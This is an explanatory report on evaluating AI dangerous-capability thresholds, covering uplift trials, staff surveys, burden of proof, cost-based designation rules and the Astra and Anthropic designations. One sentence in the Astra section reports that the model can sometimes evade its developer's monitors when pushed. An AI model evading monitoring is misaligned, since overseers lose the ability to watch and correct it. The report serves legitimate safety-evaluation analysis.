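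Some studies report odds ratios, which are easy to confuse with ratios of success rates. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the study mentioned earlier, people with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus. That would mean a 20% success rate with the model if 5% of the control group succeeded (a ratio of 4), and a 67% success rate if 30% did (a ratio of 2.2). Whether the ratio of success rates exceeds a 2.8 cut-off therefore depends on how often the control group succeeds.

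### Novices in a real laboratory

Someone with no laboratory experience may fail to carry out a written plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of hands-on work so far, the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier. Participants, most of them undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and, before they were randomly assigned to groups, four hours of training in using language models.

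All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters. The researchers blocked language models for the other 76, although four of those participants later reported using AI occasionally.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
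| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models' effect could be anywhere from cutting people's success rate by three quarters to more than doubling it. The trial had about eight times as many people per group as Anthropic's, but so few of them finished that the main result is based on nine successes.

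Hong and colleagues also looked at partial progress. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers used a statistical model to combine the results from all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, but it seems more informative. If a later AI model removed whatever stopped people at the final steps, the additional people who got that far could finish.

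The result also depends on which participants the evaluator counts. Hong and colleagues' main analysis treated the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. A determined attacker probably resembles the participants who attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 80% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

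A trial shows less if its tasks are too easy or too hard. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and basic protocols and saw no benefit from Claude, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for improvement. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, almost nobody in either group completed the core tasks. Evaluators learn most from tasks that perhaps a third of the control group can do, and they need a pilot to find them.

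Laboratory trials also go out of date. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. The control group's success rate from an old trial can still be used for comparison, but only for the same tasks and similar people.

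### Experts as the baseline

For Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, the evaluator has to compare the model with rare specialists rather than novices, because a model meets the threshold by standing in for those specialists. That used to be a demanding standard. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, models were mostly below the expert baselines of biology benchmarks in early 2023 and have since clearly exceeded most of them. On the virology test with images, Claude went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

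Since most of these question sets no longer separate a model from an expert, Anthropic relies on experts' judgments of how helpful the model is. The outside review of its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 objected that these judgments may have come from fewer than ten people, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a third of all qualified chemists would consider the model dangerous, there is a 30% chance that three chemists picked at random would include none of them. With ten chemists, the chance falls to 2%.

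The reviewers also questioned whether one of the automated tests, which involved analysing and designing RNA sequences, compared the model fairly with people. People were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at \$50 and a scientist's time at \$150 to \$250 an hour, and estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. This estimate is rough, since wages and tokens alone would give 6 to 15 times.

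Whether this comparison was unfair depends on which resource the evaluator wants to equalise. The two sides spent nearly equal hours but differed greatly in cost, and a well-resourced team choosing between hiring a specialist and buying tokens would care about cost. The evaluator should therefore also test the model with a token budget equal to the cost of the expert.

The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably didn't meet the CB-2 threshold, but they were concerned that Anthropic had not reported asking any third party to check the finding, though it had for some other risks. Outsiders can recalculate a benchmark score, but they can't tell from a published median how demanding the experts were.

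### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

For AI research, the obvious human baseline is a researcher at the company. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

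METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this survey. One was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

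The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to the risk level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and a label on the table with the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been forecasting something else or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up with the 11 who had given the reassuring answer, so corrections could only go in one direction. Checking only a model's successes for grading errors is the same mistake. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but thought employees might be more reluctant to report a high risk in a conversation than in a survey.

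One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and METR (2026) criticised the company for counting a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

Better wording might not be enough, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR found in its experiments with programmers. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it had.

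METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research, rather than on the survey. METR also questioned the choice of baseline, because a model that ran every experiment while people only chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without replacing the researchers.

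### Comparing progress with an earlier period

A developer can avoid the question of replacement by comparing how fast its models are improving with how fast they improved in the past. In April 2026, Anthropic described its threshold for automated AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. Its Mythos Preview model had improved by more than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI's help with research, so it concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

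By November, METR had spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its central estimate, quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate varies with what the evaluator compares:

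| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

The last two rows come from Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Every central estimate in the table is below a cut-off of 2, but two of the ranges cross it. A developer could therefore support either verdict by choosing a method after seeing the results.

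The comparison period may itself have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR raised this caution about growth between 2023 and 2025. Suppose a benchmark index now rises by 20 points a year, up from 10 in the comparison period. The pace has doubled, but if the normal pace was really 13 points a year, the current pace is only about 1.5 times normal.

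The evaluator also has to decide whether to count all of the speed-up or only the part that AI caused. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it. If progress has exactly doubled, AI alone would then have sped it up by a factor of about 1.8, just short of a doubling. Anthropic made a similar deduction for Mythos Preview. The deduction is reasonable if the threshold is about automation, but less so if the concern is that models will improve faster than anyone can make them safe, because then the cause hardly matters.

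Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Later in November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

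A developer that tracks its pace of progress should choose a baseline period in advance and keep it. If it compares each year only with the year before, it can miss a steady acceleration, just as it can miss a steady rise in capability if it compares each model only with the previous one. If the pace grows by 40% a year, no annual comparison would reach a twofold cut-off, but after five years progress would be more than five times as fast as at the start.

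## Making the designation when the evidence is uncertain

After testing, the developer often can't tell whether the model meets the capability threshold. With 20 tasks and a tolerated success rate of 10%, any count from zero to four successes does not establish at 95% confidence whether the model's true success rate is above or below 10%. The developer must still decide whether to place the model in the high-risk tier.

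### Who has to prove what

A developer that requires proof of a capability before designating a model as high-risk will not designate one that solves two of the 20 tasks, but a developer that designates models unless the capability is proven absent will.

Requiring proof of capability before designating a model seems fair to users, since safeguards restrict many people who have done nothing wrong. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could still have a success rate of 14%, so if developers had to prove absence, those with small tests would have to designate nearly every model.

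The developer decides how much testing to do, and if designation requires proof of capability, the developer benefits from testing less. With 20 tasks, the binomial rule designates a model with a true success rate of 25% about 59% of the time. With five tasks, the same rule requires three successes and designates that model only 10% of the time. If the developer instead has to prove that the model lacks the capability, it has a reason to test more.

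According to Anthropic, its 2025 policy required stricter safeguards for models that reached a threshold and for those the company had "not yet determined" to be "sufficiently far below" it. To avoid applying these safeguards, Anthropic therefore had to determine that a model was far enough below the threshold, a requirement that means little if weak evidence can meet it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that models had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests by February 2026, which is why the company relied on its staff survey for Opus 4.6.

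### A rule based on costs

The two burdens of proof are special cases of a more general rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the model meets the threshold, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false designation and $C_{\text{missed}}$ the cost of a missed one. Designating the model has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{missed}}$. Designating is cheaper when

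$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{missed}}}.$$

If a missed designation and a false one are equally harmful, the developer should designate the model when it is more likely than not to meet the threshold. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false designation, the developer should designate the model when $q$, the probability that it meets the threshold, exceeds 1/51, or about 2%.

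Suppose the threshold corresponds to a 10% success rate on a type of attack, and the model fails all 20 tasks. To calculate the probability that the true rate exceeds 10%, the developer needs a prior, which is a belief about the success rate before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, this probability is $0.9^{\,n+1}$ after $n$ failures in a row. For 20 tasks it is 11%, which is above the 2% cutoff, so the developer should designate the model even though it failed every task. The probability falls below 2% only after 37 failures in a row.

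This conclusion depends heavily on the prior:

| Belief before the test | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% after 20 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to get below 2% |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely | 11% | 37 |
| 50% chance that the rate exceeds 10%, with rates spread evenly on each side | 1.3% | 17 |
| 10% chance that the rate exceeds 10%, with rates spread evenly on each side | 0.15% | 4 |
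| 50% chance that the rate is exactly 15%, otherwise spread evenly below 10% | 8% | 32 |

The uniform prior starts from a 90% chance that the model is over the threshold, so it is less neutral than it looks. A developer that starts at 50% can clear the model after 17 tasks. The prior in the last row also starts at 50% but requires 32 tasks, because a model only slightly over the threshold is much harder to detect than one that succeeds half the time. A developer that picks its prior after seeing the results can therefore justify either decision. It should write the prior down beforehand, perhaps basing it on how earlier models did, and check whether other reasonable priors lead to the same decision.

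The number of clean tasks needed to leave a model undesignated rises slowly with how much worse a miss is than a false designation. With the uniform prior, the developer needs 22 clean tasks if a miss is 10 times as bad and 65 if it is 1,000 times as bad, so a hundredfold disagreement about the ratio changes the required testing only about threefold. The ratio can still decide a particular case. After 20 clean tasks, the model has an 11% chance of being over the threshold, and the developer should designate it only if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false designation.

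The rule also shows how much further testing is worth. If a false designation costs 1 unit and a miss costs 50, not designating the model after 20 clean tasks has an expected cost of about 5.5 units, and designating it has an expected cost of about 0.9. A perfect further test could save at most 0.9 units, so the 17 additional tasks are worth building only if they cost less than that. The developer can designate the model first and run the tasks afterwards, so that a false designation lasts for weeks rather than the model's whole life.

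All these figures concern the success rate on the kind of task in the test. The chance that poor elicitation or unrepresentative tasks hid the capability must be added to them, and running more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it. If the developer puts that chance at 3%, no number of clean tasks will bring $q$ below 2%.

### How Astra became a Critical model

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra began when it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day. It brought in isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. The Critical tier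 requires safeguards during development, and the possibility that Astra had reached that tier was enough to trigger them.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold, the company's first designation at that level. It released the model two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the evidence. Several of the tests involve V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

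| Test | Astra's result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | Astra may have seen the flaws in training |
| 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends | Took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two zero-day flaws | All in one piece of software |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 software components, all but one with zero-day flaws | Broke 10, compared with 1 for Sol | Components resemble OpenAI's own systems, where other layers of defence surround them |
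| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | Broke out of the browser and ran commands on the computer | One product |
| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours | One product, and the attacker already has an account |

The perfect score is the weakest of these results. ExploitBench gives the model a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so it doesn't test whether the model can find new flaws. It also gives full credit if any of five attempts runs the attacker's code. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI built the set of 20 newer flaws because of such contamination. The two zero-days that Astra found during testing are better evidence for the Critical tier than the score.

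The expert-led tests come closest to the wording of the threshold. The experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to share the work. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Repeating the test under normal conditions was a good way to resolve the doubt raised by the missing protections.

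The outside evidence is more mixed. Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Astra did exploit a browser's JavaScript engine in Irregular's tests, but the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, was off. Astra also solved none of the Elite challenges, but there were only seven, according to the system card, and seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. Irregular's targets and set-up also differed from OpenAI's, so Irregular's finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

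The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes two successes against hardened products. If OpenAI had picked those two products at random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that Astra can break more than 22% of such products. But OpenAI chose them, and it describes its targets as "including" a browser and an operating system, so there may have been other attempts, and two successes in ten attempts would be much weaker evidence than two in two.

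Two products can still be enough to meet the threshold if "many" refers to machines, because a single working attack on a widely used browser threatens an enormous number of computers. If "many" refers to different kinds of system, such as power stations, banks and hospitals, the tests provide little evidence that Astra meets it. They also don't establish that Astra can develop exploits "of all severity levels".

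However, a model also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This condition doesn't include the word "many", and it fits the expert-led tests better. It is still debatable whether breaking one browser on a laboratory machine counts as a complete attack.

The designation was right in any case. OpenAI didn't need to prove that Astra could break many kinds of system, because after the browser and operating-system results the chance that it could was far above 2%. AISI's later finding that Astra took over a hardened network in every run it finished supports this. But OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold, and for the condition about many systems, "may meet" would have described the evidence better. The wording matters because people may compare the next model with Astra and treat the Critical label as a measurement.

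OpenAI could release Astra so soon after designating it because the company had been building safeguards since early August. The designation determined which safeguards the model needed, and OpenAI then separately judged them sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the models' cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers push it to.

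### Designating as a precaution

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025 with less evidence. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them anyway. It had found that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them, but expected that models might soon. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic therefore began preparing the safeguards before it had a model that required them.

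Much of the work was already done because of this preparation, so a false designation would require less extra effort. Anthropic also kept the restrictions narrow. The filters targeted long sequences of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not single facts that anyone could look up. Since a false designation would have only minor downsides, even a modest probability that the model was dangerous justified the step. Anthropic added that it could refine the protections before it needed them. That is a real benefit, but it would apply to any model, so it doesn't help determine whether this one was dangerous.

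OpenAI designated Astra as High in biology and chemistry on a similar basis. Astra exceeded the cut-offs on three of four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High "precautionarily". One of these tests was a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, below the cut-off of 80%, but OpenAI also calculated a score of 90% by counting every refused or evasive answer as correct.

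Counting refusals and evasions as correct puts the burden of proof on showing that the model lacks the capability. That choice doesn't decide the result here, however. The two scores imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasions, so Astra answered 44 questions and got 86% of them right. If it had done equally well on the 16 it avoided, it would still have exceeded the cut-off. A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated. Astra exceeded the cut-off on one of the remaining two tests and fell short on the other.

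### Anthropic's move away from yes-or-no thresholds

Anthropic used to classify a test by whether it could "rule in" or "rule out" a threshold. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would now emphasize these terms less and focus more on the overall level of risk, taking safeguards into account. It must still say whether a model has crossed each threshold.

Part of the reason was that the model had saturated many of the most objective tests. The remaining evidence consisted of performance trends, which are noisy and describe the past, and staff reports, which are subjective. The wording of the thresholds also caused problems. Read literally, the CB-2 threshold at the time covered any model that gave expert teams "significant help", and Anthropic acknowledged that many models already did so by making people more productive. Under that reading, a developer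 that designates every model it can't clear would have had to designate all of those models. Anthropic interpreted the threshold as requiring a much larger change, and later reworded it.

A developer that judges overall risk doesn't have to let a one-point difference in a score decide the designation, and it can act on dangers its tiers don't cover. For example, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its cyber abilities. This was one of the strictest limits the company had placed on a model, and Anthropic stated that its scaling policy had not required it.

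The disadvantage of relying on the developer's judgment is that outsiders can't easily check it. If a model exceeds a cut-off and the developer still calls the risk low, a reader needs to know whether the developer thinks the test was misleading or the safeguards are strong. A weakness in the safeguards would overturn the low rating only if the rating relied on them. It is probably best to publish the probability that the model meets the threshold separately from the estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards.

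Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the risk more formally with a Bayesian network. The evaluator breaks a threat into linked variables, gives each a probability that depends on the others, and updates the network as evidence arrives. For phishing, the variables might include how convincing the model's messages are, how well it tailors them to a victim, how many an attacker can send and how many the filters stop. The network would provide the expected harm used in the cost rule. But evaluators would have to guess many of the probabilities, and a precise-looking total could hide this, so they should report which guesses affect the result most.

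### A designation based on future models

Anthropic's November 2026 decision about AI research went beyond precaution about an existing model. On 9 November, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

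The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. A doubling that came only from hiring more staff or buying more computing power wouldn't count.

There is a good argument for including expectations, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic warned in its first filing, in October, that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before.

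Weighing the harm of a missed designation against the harm of a false one would have supported an earlier decision. METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 from Anthropic's benchmark index, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is about 40%. Setting aside the policy's other conditions, a developer should designate at that probability if a missed designation would do more than one and a half times as much harm as a false one. By METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's August report already implied a factor of 1.97.

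People who had seen the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed it by early November. If the July date is right, the designation came almost four months late.

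Outsiders can't test a designation based on expectations. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or when Anthropic expects it. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them. Anthropic could publish a forecast of the size of the speed-up without explaining how to achieve it, so the concern about helping other developers applies more to the methods than to the forecast.

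The designation's practical effect is also hard to identify. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes recording critical development activity and using AI to look for insider threats from both people and AI systems. Later in November, the company delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety and said no incident had prompted it. The designation may have contributed, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

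### Warning margins and late detection

A developer can also prepare for future models by setting an alert threshold below the high-risk threshold, as Google does for each of its Critical levels. To give the developer time to respond, the margin between the two thresholds should be at least the expected rate of progress multiplied by the time from one assessment to the end of the response.

In the invented hospital example, the cut-off for designation is 60%. Suppose scores rise by 3 points a month. The developer tests every four months, takes a month to analyse the results and needs three months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after a test, and eight months go by before the safeguards are ready. Scores rise by 24 points in that time, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 36%.

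Chance errors require a larger margin. With one run on each of 20 networks, the developer must set the alert at five successes, or 25%, to have a 90% chance of catching a model with a true rate of 36%. But a model with a true rate of 20%, which is more than a year away from the cut-off, would then trigger the alert 37% of the time. These false alarms are acceptable if an alert leads only to closer analysis, but they would be wasteful if every alert brought the full safeguards.

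Progress may also come in jumps. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Sol broke one of 22 targets and Astra broke ten, a rise from 5% to 45%. An alert set at 25% would not have gone off until Astra was tested. A developer can reduce this problem by testing during training instead of waiting for a finished model.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model how late a set of tests will detect that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They place all dangers on a single scale from mild to severe and estimate the system's ability as the most severe danger that any test detects. They assume that a test never detects a danger beyond the system's true ability, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

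Let $y_t$ be the model's true level at time $t$, $y^*$ the threshold, and $r(u)$ the sensitivity of the tests to dangers at level $u$. Once the model has passed the threshold, the probability that the tests show it is

$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The probability of detection is zero when the model crosses the threshold, because there has not yet been anything above the threshold to detect. If the sensitivity $r$ is constant, the probability is $1-e^{-rd}$, where $d$ is how far the model has gone past the threshold. Suppose the scale measures months of progress and $r$ is 0.5 per month. The estimate is about two months too low on average, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only six months after the crossing. An alert threshold set six months of progress lower would give a 95% chance of a warning by the time the model crosses the original threshold.

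The lag gets longer where there are no good tests. If $r(u)$ is zero over some range, the model can move through that range without becoming any easier to detect. This can happen when models saturate the old tests before anyone has built harder ones. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used to assess the High tier in cybersecurity because models had saturated them, and Astra has reached the top of ExploitBench. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests close to current ability and tests for more severe dangers, so that progress beyond the known range doesn't go unnoticed for long. They also find that competition between developers can leave too few resources for good tests, or keep developers from acting on the results.

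Tests can overstate a model's ability, although the analysis assumes they never do. Contamination, unrealistic feedback and lenient grading can all push a safe model over the threshold, and a larger margin makes such false alarms more common. Using a single scale is also a simplification, since a model may be very good at finding flaws but poor at avoiding detection. The analysis is still a useful reminder that an evaluator who waits for a clear exceedance will usually be late.

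Measuring a margin below a threshold also requires the threshold to stay fixed. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, roughly seven to nine months apart. If a new version changes a Critical level, the developer should report for a while how models compare with both the old and the new wording. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the margin shrank because the model improved or because the threshold moved.

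### What it costs to designate too much

Designating every capable model as high-risk would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous one, which matters if warnings come late and a miss would do serious harm. The main objection is that safeguards also block useful work, including work that prevents attacks. A security team needs to demonstrate an exploit to learn whether a flaw is serious, so safeguards that keep the exploit from criminals can also keep it from the team.

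OpenAI measured how much Astra's standard safeguards restrict legitimate security work. With them, Astra completed 2.4% of legitimate requests to build a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92%. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks or work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

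The programme for defenders answers the objection well, but only for people who can join it. At release, advanced cyber work was open to a small group of testers. A hospital's only IT employee may find it harder to get approval than a large security company, even though the hospital may need the help more. If attackers meanwhile use other models to find flaws that the hospital can't look for, a false designation also makes the hospital less secure. A missed designation could then be only 5 times as harmful as a false one, rather than 50 times, and the developer should designate only if the probability that the model is high-risk is above 17%.

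Most of this friction already existed at the High tier. Sol, a High model, completed only 5% of the exploit requests and 8% of the simulated attacks without special access. The added burden of the Critical designation comes more from delays to development and from monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which OpenAI says takes significant computing power. A developer should compare each tier with the one below it, because comparing it with having no safeguards overstates the burden of moving up.

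Over-designation also does harm that usage figures don't measure. If every new model is High, users and governments can no longer tell from the label which ones deserve attention, and staff may treat the process as routine. Models may be becoming dangerous enough that most new ones belong in a high tier, but then the developer needs a higher tier to distinguish between them. It could also vary the safeguards with the probability that a model is high-risk, for example by adding monitoring at 2% and restricting access at 20%. Unnecessary monitoring harms users less than unnecessary restrictions do, so monitoring should start at a lower probability.

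### What should lift a designation

A precautionary designation should be easier to lift than one based on proof, but developers rarely state what would lift it. When Anthropic designated Opus 4, it said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. OpenAI is more specific about Astra's High designation in biology, saying that laboratory uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". Neither company says what result would be enough.

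Under the cost rule, the developer should lift the designation when the probability that the model meets the threshold falls below the level that justified designating it, which is 2% in the example. Once the model has succeeded a few times, more tests of the same kind will seldom bring the probability that low. With the uniform prior, a model with no successes needs 37 tasks to get below 2%. One genuine success raises the total to 56. If the model solved five of the first 20 tasks, it would have to fail the next 96 in a row.

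Evidence that the original successes were not genuine can justify lifting a designation much faster. If the evaluator finds that all five relied on leaked answers, those runs are not evidence of the model's ability, and the evaluator can start from zero with a new set of tasks. The evaluator should check the failures just as carefully.

A realistic trial can also change the conclusion if it is precise enough. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was not precise enough, because its interval for the core tasks extended up to a ratio of 2.62. To lift a biological designation, the developer would need a trial whose participants and elicitation match the threat, and whose interval for uplift has an upper limit below a level the developer declared acceptable beforehand.

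Months of safe use are weaker evidence that a model is safe if it has been designated high-risk and released with filters. If nobody has built a weapon with Opus 4, the filters may have stopped people who tried, or nobody may have tried. The record supports continuing to release the model with filters, but it doesn't show what would happen without them. The developer could learn more by checking what the filters blocked and testing whether the model's unfiltered answers would have helped someone build a weapon.

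Changes outside the model can also justify lifting a designation. Software makers will fix the particular flaws that Astra found, but Astra will still be able to find others. If defenders used AI to remove most such flaws from critical systems, the same model might no longer meet the threshold. The developer would have to retest it against the improved systems. A change in the threshold's wording is not evidence about the model, so a developer that lifts a designation after such a change should say whether the model would still meet the old wording.

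By the time a long trial ends, the developer has usually replaced the model. The result still matters because later models inherit the designation, as they did at Anthropic after Opus 4. A trial that clears the old model shows the presumption began too early, but it can't clear a more capable successor. The successor needs its own tests, or an argument that it is no more capable in the relevant respects.

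Anthropic's November designation will be especially hard to lift, because it is based partly on expectations about models that didn't exist at the time. If progress slows, the company can say it still expects progress to accelerate later. It could prevent this by giving the forecast a date and a figure, such as a doubling of the pace by June 2027, and committing to review the designation if that doesn't happen.
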